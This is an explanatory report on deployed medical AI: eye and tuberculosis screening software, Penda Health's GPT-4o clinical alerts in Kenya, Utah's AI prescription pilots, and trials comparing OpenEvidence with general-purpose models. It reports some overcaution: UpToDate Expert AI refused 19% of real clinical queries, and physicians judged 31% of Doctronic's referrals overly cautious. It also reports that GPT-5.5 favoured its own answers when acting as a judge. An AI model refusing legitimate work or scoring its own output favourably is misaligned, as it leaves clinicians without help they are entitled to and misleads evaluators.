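For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's eye-screening system by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and the company worked with Thailand's health ministry. Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system could give a result while the patient was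 still there.

To avoid mistakes, Google had set the system to reject any photograph that was not clear enough. But the nurses were busy, and many worked in rooms they could not make properly dark. In the first six months the system rejected about a fifth of the images, and nurses spent time retaking pictures. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another site on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong, and some found it hard to take time off work. Each image also had to be uploaded for analysis, so a clinic with a slow connection could fall far behind. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

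Photographs that the system cannot grade can greatly increase referrals. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people, 10 of whom need a specialist, with a system that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If the system can grade every photograph, it refers 9 ill people and 4 or 5 healthy ones, about 14 in all. If it cannot grade the photographs of 20 people and the clinic refers all 20, the system refers about 11 of the remaining 80, bringing the total to 31. Referrals more than double although the system is just as accurate on the photographs it can grade, and the extra patients take up appointments with specialists who are in short supply.

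A better model that could grade dimmer photographs would reject fewer of them, but a darker room, a better camera or a faster connection would also help. A narrow system can learn from poor photographs if its makers collect enough of them.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, researchers followed patients through the national programme. The system found 91.4% of the people with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who read the same images. Both cleared about 95% of the people without it. The researchers still warned that any large programme must take account of clinics' working conditions.

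Google and a Bangkok hospital funded that study, and Google also makes frontier models. This is a weak case of indirect dependence on frontier models, because Google built the network before large language models existed and earned its money mostly from advertising. IDx, a much smaller company, built a comparable product.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

TB killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, and about a quarter of those who have it go undiagnosed or unreported. Clinics often screen for it by asking about symptoms, which misses many cases. According to *Bridging the analog divide*, over 60% of people with TB report no cough. X-rays can reveal the disease earlier, but many places have nobody trained to read them.

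Two of the best-known AI products for tuberculosis screening are CAD4TB, from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, and qXR, from Qure.ai in India. A worker takes a chest X-ray, sometimes with a portable machine in a tent or a van. The software scores it, from 0 to 100 for CAD4TB and from 0 to 1 for qXR, usually within a couple of minutes. People who score above a threshold give a sample of sputum (phlegm) for a more expensive laboratory test that detects the bacterium's DNA, most commonly Xpert. Those who test positive start treatment.

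Both products use neural networks, and neither company has published how large its networks are. Qure.ai trained an early version of its X-ray software on 2.3 million images. Both products can run on modest hardware. In a trial in Malawi, CAD4TB ran on a dedicated computer at the clinic, and qXR can also work offline.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) first recommended software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis (TB), in place of human readers, for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, its experts set three products to catch 90% of TB cases and found little difference in accuracy between the software and human readers. The comparison may understate the software's value, because the doctors who read X-rays in many clinics have less training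 than those in the studies. WHO's 2025 guidelines left the recommendation unchanged. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice carried by the European patient group EATG.

Several products performed about equally well in independent comparisons. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, six products, including those from Qure.ai and Delft Imaging, matched an expert reader. Researchers have also compared five products on 3,927 adults with a persistent cough in seven countries. When set to catch 90% of TB cases, CAD4TB correctly ruled out TB in 73.8% of the people without it, and qXR did so in about 70%. Accuracy was lower for people with HIV, whose X-rays often show fewer signs of TB, and for people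 who had had TB before, whose lungs may be scarred.

### Where to set the threshold

Each programme must choose the score above which it tests people. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied this choice in Uganda, where qXR screened 52,835 people, most of them with no cough. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was 79.1% and specificity 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% but cut specificity to 83.6%.

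Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 80 of whom have TB, close to the Ugandan rate. At a threshold of 0.5, it tests about 580 people and finds 63 cases. At 0.1, it tests about 1,700 and finds 72. Finding the nine extra cases takes about 1,120 more tests, or roughly 130 for each. At $10.51 a test, the price in a recent trial in southern Africa, each extra case costs about $1,360.

Sung and colleagues did not test anyone who scored below 0.1, so these figures depend on their assumption that one in a thousand of those people had TB. If the rate were three in a thousand, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would fall from 79.1% to 65.6%.

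The researchers also tried separate thresholds by sex and age, because men are more likely to have TB and older people are more likely to have lungs that look abnormal for other reasons. The separate thresholds raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without reducing specificity. The gain is small, but it required no new model.

### Cases found and treated

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi. The trial assigned 1,462 adults to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an X-ray read by an older version of CAD4TB. Within 56 days, 15 of the 497 people in the X-ray group had started TB treatment, compared with 5 of the 473 who had usual care. The median wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days with usual care.

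These numbers are small. Treatment began at 2.86 times the rate in the usual-care group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 7.87. At the end, two people in each of these groups still had undiagnosed TB. The trial tested a package that included HIV testing, an on-site X-ray machine and staff to run it, so the software's own contribution is unclear. The software also screened out fewer than a third of the people X-rayed, since 305 of 448 scored above the threshold.

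The package cost about $20 more per person than usual care. MacPherson and colleagues simulated the results 1,000 times, and in every run each extra year of healthy life cost at least $1,200, three times Malawi's annual income per person. They add that 56 days may be too short to capture the benefits. But *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* reports that at a clinic in Karachi, using the software to choose whom to test cost 19–37% less than testing everyone who had symptoms.

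When screening takes place outside clinics, most of the money goes on reaching people. In *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, Harkare, Verjans and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of screening 20,023 adults in South Africa and Lesotho with CAD4TB software. The programme found 72 cases and cost $392,695, or $5,454 per case. Each software reading cost 80 cents, so free software would have saved about $16,000, or 4% of the total. The biggest expense was staff in South Africa and vehicle hire in mountainous Lesotho.

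Where a programme screens matters far more than what it pays for software. The programme in that trial found TB in fewer than 0.4% of people. In a crowded district of Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) has used this kind of software to screen more than 20,000 people, and nearly 5% had confirmed TB. More than 60% of them had reported no symptoms, according to *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025), which draws on MSF's experience. Uganda now has 95 mobile X-ray units with such software, covering more than half of its districts. HEJNU's *Uganda expands community TB screening with AI powered mobile X ray units* reports that earlier American-funded systems there had screened over 150,000 people and found more than 4,600 cases. Neither programme had a comparison group, so some of these people might have got a diagnosis anyway.

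Min and colleagues have also seen the software go unused, or staff use it wrongly, because they had no protocols for introducing it or follow-up support. Poor X-rays produce unreliable scores, and the software is bad at recognising them. Many users do not know they can change the threshold, although scores vary with the make of X-ray machine and even between versions of the same product. A portable machine with software and a three-year warranty can cost up to $100,000, and donors who pay for it do not always pay for the sputum tests and treatment that must follow.

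### Newer and larger models

Updates have improved the TB software. In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study of 9,914 people in rural South Africa, version 5 of CAD4TB caught as many cases as a radiologist but raised more false alarms. Version 6 matched the radiologist on both counts. But 19 of the 99 people with confirmed TB had X-rays that the radiologist judged normal, so, as with mammograms, the image limits what any reader can find.

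For other groups of patients, better training data may help more than a bigger network. The WHO does not recommend the software for children under 15, whose TB looks different on an X-ray. When tested on South African children, CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* reports that its AUC rose to 0.72 after further training on 445 children's X-rays. An AUC of 0.72 is still too low for routine use, but the gain is large for a few hundred images.

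Some larger image models cover many diseases. The best known for the eye is RETFound, which researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital published in 2023. It has about 300 million parameters, more than ten times as many as Google's 2016 network, and learned from 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images before the researchers adapted it to particular diseases. Its main advantage is that adapting it requires fewer labelled examples, which could help with rarer diseases or with groups such as children, for whom data are scarce. Companies that screen for retinopathy already have plenty of labelled images, so they have less to gain, and it is unclear whether a model like RETFound would beat their products in a clinic.

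Such models might add more by finding other diseases in the same picture. In the American trial, IDx-DR returned a negative result for 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because its makers had not built it to look for this sign. But Abràmoff and colleagues point out that the evidence for early detection is much weaker for glaucoma than for diabetic retinopathy, so finding more cases would not necessarily save more sight.

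## Chatbots and decision support in primary care

Patients come to primary care with problems as varied as a fever, a sore back or a baby who will not feed, and the clinician has a few minutes to decide which of hundreds of conditions could explain them. A program that reads retinal photographs, by contrast, is built for a question its makers chose in advance. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors outside hospital affect about 12 million American adults a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, patients often see someone who has less training than a doctor and no senior colleague to ask.

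General-purpose language models can process notes about any complaint, and some clinics now use them during ordinary visits. The best evidence of their effects comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year in practice.

### When to interrupt a clinician

Penda's first decision support used decision trees, not a language model. Penda built the trees into its electronic records around 2019 to remind clinicians of the national guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to the guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also working on quality in other ways. But the trees covered few conditions, and Penda still saw many errors in history-taking, diagnosis and treatment.

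In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a button that sent the clinician's notes to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025. This version sends the notes automatically whenever the clinician types in a key field, such as the main complaint, diagnosis or medicines, and then leaves it. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

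Penda used trial and error to decide when to call the model. It first tried calling it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and sample cases for each alert colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, trigger a red alert. Early versions also did this for gaps in the patient's history, but so often that Penda relaxed the rule to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

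Penda used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and whose size it has not published. Penda chose it because it learned well from a few examples and answered quickly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did better on hard medical questions but took too long for a clinician with a patient in the room. Penda did not train the model further, so it can replace GPT-4o with any other general-purpose model.

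### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know that the study was testing a tool, or which clinicians had it.

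| Type of error | Fewer errors with AI Consult, first month | Fewer errors with AI Consult, following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first month's gains in diagnosis and treatment could have been due to chance. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, but it made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during that month, then began coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, and every clinician learned how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among the other clinicians, whose alerts were recorded but not shown. Much of the benefit therefore came from getting people to use a model they already had.

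The relative figures don't show how many errors remained. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the physicians saw treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the figures are about 35% and 29%. These judgements were rough, since two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance. Random disagreement should make the tool look less useful than it is. There is also a bias in the tool's favour, because the physicians saw only notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some clinicians may have made the same decisions they would have made without it and recorded their reasons better.

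Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among those with the tool and hardly changed among the rest. In other fields, the worry is that doctors will lose skills by relying on AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had got used to AI found growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before they began using it. Both findings are tentative, because the colonoscopy study had no randomised comparison group and Penda's clinicians never had to work without the tool.

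Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, and only about four in ten answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they felt no better, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients' reports may be a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

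One patient in each group died after a visit in which the software had produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician had no access to the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, for whom the alerts recommended oxygen. The infant's visit was early in the first month, when the alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

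### The randomised trial

A stricter test of the effect on patients' health followed immediately, with funding from the Gates Foundation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The trial report gives the GPT-4o version as May 2025, probably a mistake for May 2024, since enrolment began in April 2025.

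The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

The raw count slightly favours working without AI, but the adjusted result leans towards AI. Because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range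 from 13 fewer to 1 more. Because the estimate changed direction after adjustment, it is only weak evidence that AI helps, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, and the harm from a missed case of high blood pressure may take years to appear. The researchers found no improvement in diagnosing high blood pressure, with new diagnoses in 4.7% of eligible adults in the AI group and 5.5% in the other. The tool also did not change how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

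The notes did improve again. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnoses and treatment plans. Model fees were about 4 cents a patient, which would come to about $16,000 a year for all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, not counting the software and the staff who support it. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least partly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28%. The trial did not include the incentives that Penda had offered clinicians earlier in the year. A more accurate model could improve the few bad alerts, but there was far more to gain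 from clinicians acting on the good ones.

Errors that AI Consult failed to flag are a better argument for a stronger model. In the earlier study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's final treatment rating was green. Some of these may reflect disagreements among the physicians. But three safety reports from the AI group described real misses, including one involving a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

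### From the frontier to a cheap model

Penda's tool clearly depended on an earlier frontier model, GPT-4o. It was among the most capable models when OpenAI released it, but OpenAI had stronger ones by the time the trial began. OpenAI reports that its models' score on HealthBench, its own test of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, doubled between GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model from April 2025.

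Smaller models soon overtook GPT-4o on the same test. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its GPT-4.1 models, which scored higher at about a twenty-fifth of the price. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored nearly as well as o3 and can run on a single data-centre graphics card. A high score does not guarantee useful alerts about a Nairobi clinician's notes, so Penda would have to try a smaller model in its clinics before relying on it. But a clinic network that wanted such a tool today would not need a frontier model to match the one in the trial, and could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

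Penda's patients would keep everything they have now if work on new frontier models paused. Agweyu and colleagues do expect newer versions to reason better, and they describe their result as a benchmark for its time. If development had stopped in 2022, before GPT-4, Penda would probably still be relying on decision trees.

### Conversations with actors

AI Consult reads what a clinician has written and never speaks to the patient. Other systems interview the patient and suggest a diagnosis, but researchers have tested most of these without patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of language models with doctors. Three used written cases, three used actors, and two used records of real emergency patients.

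The three studies with actors all come from Google, whose system AMIE questions people by text chat. In the first, from 2025, AMIE and 20 primary care physicians interviewed actors playing 159 different patients. AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the physicians. A later version could also look at skin photographs, ECGs and documents, and its top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the physicians. In the third study, which covered several visits by each patient, 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans.

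These are large gaps, but the physicians had to type in an unfamiliar chat window and could not examine anybody. The patients were also played by actors who knew their parts, while real patients forget things, contradict themselves and leave early. The choice of model matters more for the argument about a pause. The first AMIE was a further-trained version of PaLM 2, Google's leading model of 2023. The other two used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's lighter, cheaper line, so beating physicians at this task did not require the best model of the day.

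In tests on written cases, too, doctors using a model can score well below the model alone. In a 2024 randomised trial, physicians scored 74% on six cases without help and 76% with access to GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But in a 2025 trial on how to treat patients, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores from 36% to 43%, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors may find it easier to accept advice on what to do next than advice that their diagnosis is wrong.

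From the notes of 76 real emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a close one for 67%, compared with 55% for physicians. It did not treat any of them, so the comparison cannot show whether patients would have fared better. Randomised trials with real patients have begun to appear, and Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026 besides their own. One tested a chatbot that helps people move from primary care to a specialist, and the other tested a primary care chatbot designed with the community that would use it.

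### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than Kenya by allowing AI to make some decisions itself. A state programme lets officials suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the programme opened a 12-month pilot in which AI from Doctronic, a company that also runs a free health chatbot, renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. Patients prove who they are and upload a photograph of their pill bottle or its label. The software checks the photograph against a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it sends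 a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise, a physician takes over. The software can renew 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and contraceptives, but no controlled substances. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. Under the agreement, they then review all decisions for the next 1,000 patients after the decisions are made, and later 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second stage, in which 10% of cases are checked.

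In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician looked at the disputed ones, 97% of all the renewal recommendations had at least one physician's approval. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The sample was also small. Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in the stage that covers the first 250 patients.

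None of these figures measures patients' health. Doctronic justifies the pilot by arguing that people who run out of medicine fall ill, but the agreed benchmarks cover approval rates, agreement with physicians, speed and satisfaction. They don't measure whether more patients keep taking their medicine. The company must report any harm it learns of.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's software, unlike a pharmacist, cannot take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. A cuff at home or access to the patient's medical record might solve this problem, but a larger language model would not. In May the state examined whether to require access to records.

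A later pilot allows an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions. The company began offering acne treatment in October 2026, from $4.99 a month. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the AI chooses from a short list of skin treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for harm that its AI causes. The pilot is too new to have results.

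It is unclear which models either company uses. Doctronic's agreement describes a "multi-agent" system in which a language model also checks the conversations, but it does not name the model. Neither task seems to need a frontier model. A renewal follows a fixed list of questions about a known drug, and software has long been able to look up drug interactions. A language model makes the exchange easier for the patient and can handle unexpected answers, but an online form and a set of rules could do much of the rest.

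### Could a narrow system do this work?

A narrow system could do some of Penda's work too. The decision trees did well on the conditions they covered, and a few conditions account for a large share of visits. In the randomised trial, 60% of patients had a fever or an infection. A simple checklist might do more than a chatbot to improve the treatment of childhood fever in ten thousand clinics.

Rule-based tools are harder to extend to rarer conditions. Michigan Public (2026) reports the case of Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. One case proves little, but it seems unlikely that anyone would build a separate program for each rare condition a clinic sees. Rule-based tools also require clinicians to enter facts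 in fixed fields, which takes time, whereas a language model can read ordinary notes.

Penda adapted its model mostly through written instructions about local diseases and guidelines, so it did not need one trained further on medical data. Clinicians still complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get and departed from Kenyan guidelines. Better instructions might fix both problems without a better model.

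Language is a stronger reason to use a general-purpose model when patients, rather than clinicians, type the input. Penda's clinicians turn a patient's account into medical notes before the software processes it. A chatbot for patients has to interpret their own words in whichever language they use, but most of the text that models learn medicine from comes from rich countries.

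## General and specialised language models on doctors' questions

Penda adapted a general-purpose model by giving it written instructions. Many American doctors instead use products made for medicine. The best known is OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites the medical literature. It grew by giving clinicians free access and selling advertisements. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, does a similar job for readers of UpToDate, a long-established reference work.

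If specialised products answer doctors' questions better than the most capable general-purpose models, doctors may gain little from the next frontier model. In June 2026 two research teams compared one such product, OpenEvidence, with leading general-purpose models and came to opposite conclusions.

### Two contests with different winners

The first team, at NYU Langone Health, published its results in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June, with Vishwanath as lead author and Eric Oermann as senior author. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, gives the scores:

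| | Exam questions (MedQA), % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real queries, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. The team used 500 of these and 500 items from HealthBench, the OpenAI test on which GPT-4o's successors had improved quickly. The real queries were 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them, and three of them rated each answer. They also scored the AI summaries in Google's search results, which scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical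 products. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the real queries, while the general-purpose models refused 1–3%. The physicians found no significant difference in safety.

The MedQA result is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by only 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500. The questions and answers are also public, so models may have been trained on them. The real queries are better evidence because they were private.

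Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, according to Palmer's *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026). This led to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers put 620 questions to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Doctors had typed the questions into OpenEvidence during one week in June. The general-purpose models could search the web, but the researchers did little to tailor the models' instructions.

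The raters were 149 practising physicians in 36 states, each of whom saw questions from their own specialty. They compared two unlabelled answers side by side and said which was better, and by how much, on five measures. The main outcome was the *win difference*, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. In the other 40% they saw no difference. The table shows each system's average against its three rivals:

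| Win difference, percentage points | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Source quality | Completeness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 | −3.8 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 | −30.2 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when the researchers counted only answers that a doctor called "much better", so many of its wins were modest. Doctors tended to favour longer answers, which hurt GPT-5.5 because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter. It also led by 22.6 points on accuracy among doctors without an OpenEvidence account, compared with 33.8 points among those with one.

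OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect against bias in the analysis, but not against bias in the choice of questions or in who agreed to answer. The raters also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and agreement was weakest on how easy an answer was to check.

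### Why the results differ

OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies. Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, points out that the NYU team tested the systems in autumn 2025 and February 2026, and calls the paper obsolete on arrival. Feng's team used the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June 2026. They also tested newer general-purpose models, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other, so the choice of general-purpose models cannot fully explain the reversal.

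The studies also used different questions, and each took them from users of one of the tools it compared. Doctors may take different problems to different tools. In Spichak (2026), *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, questions from OpenEvidence's users will suit OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that his colleagues' questions to GPT were short, while those in Feng's study were far longer.

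But the choice of questions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Feng's team also used 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the tests in the NYU study. OpenEvidence won on these too, with an accuracy lead of 14.1 points, although in the NYU study it had scored 14 to 25 points below the general-purpose models on HealthBench. The obvious remaining difference is the scoring. The NYU team used a panel of three AI models to score the HealthBench answers, while Feng's physicians compared answers directly.

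Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, argues that AI judges tend to reward answers that resemble their own. Feng's team tested this by having the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. GPT-5.5 did favour its own answers, and the models' rankings often differed from the doctors'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, so a bias towards answers like their own probably does not explain all of OpenEvidence's deficit at NYU. Different marking criteria may explain some of the rest. Answers on HealthBench earn credit only for meeting listed criteria, while a doctor comparing two answers can reward anything that seems useful.

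### The companies' replies

Spichak reports that after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal to retract the paper. The company said the NYU researchers had wanted access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it turned them down. The refusal could explain the paper only if it came before 1 December 2025, when the team submitted it. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The team did have a stake in the subject, since NYU doctors were developing their own clinical language model. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the researchers suggested hospitals build models from their own data and use them alongside general-purpose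 ones.

OpenEvidence's complaint about leaked exam questions is fair. The journal's reviewers had raised it too, and the team added the 100 real queries in response. UpToDate objected that this sample was too small and that other researchers could not reproduce it, because the team published only some of the questions. Neither objection shows that the clinical products are better. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had no part in the study, both found the real queries its most compelling part.

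In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had answered every MedQA question correctly. The company had explained over the summer why such scores mean little, and its own perfect score is no better as evidence.

### Two further tests

ARISE, a research network whose members include doctors at Stanford, tested how often these systems give dangerous advice. Its NOHARM test uses questions that doctors had sent to specialists about real patients. Palmer reports that four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. Most of these errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. The differences among the four clinical products could have been due to chance. ARISE had published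 some sample cases and its marking scheme before the companies gave it access, which might have helped their products a little, but the gap between them and the general-purpose models is wide. UpToDate did not take part.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems on material in Chinese. Every system answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines correctly. The researchers then gave them 365 laboratory reports from real patients without saying what the problem was. A system had to notice, say, that a patient's liver results suggested scarring, calculate the risk, find the rule that applied and recommend what to do. It earned points for each step, but none for a case in which it made a critical safety error. Scores ranged from 18% to 45% of the available points. All the systems were fairly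 good at picking out the relevant findings, but on average they earned only 16% of the points for recommendations.

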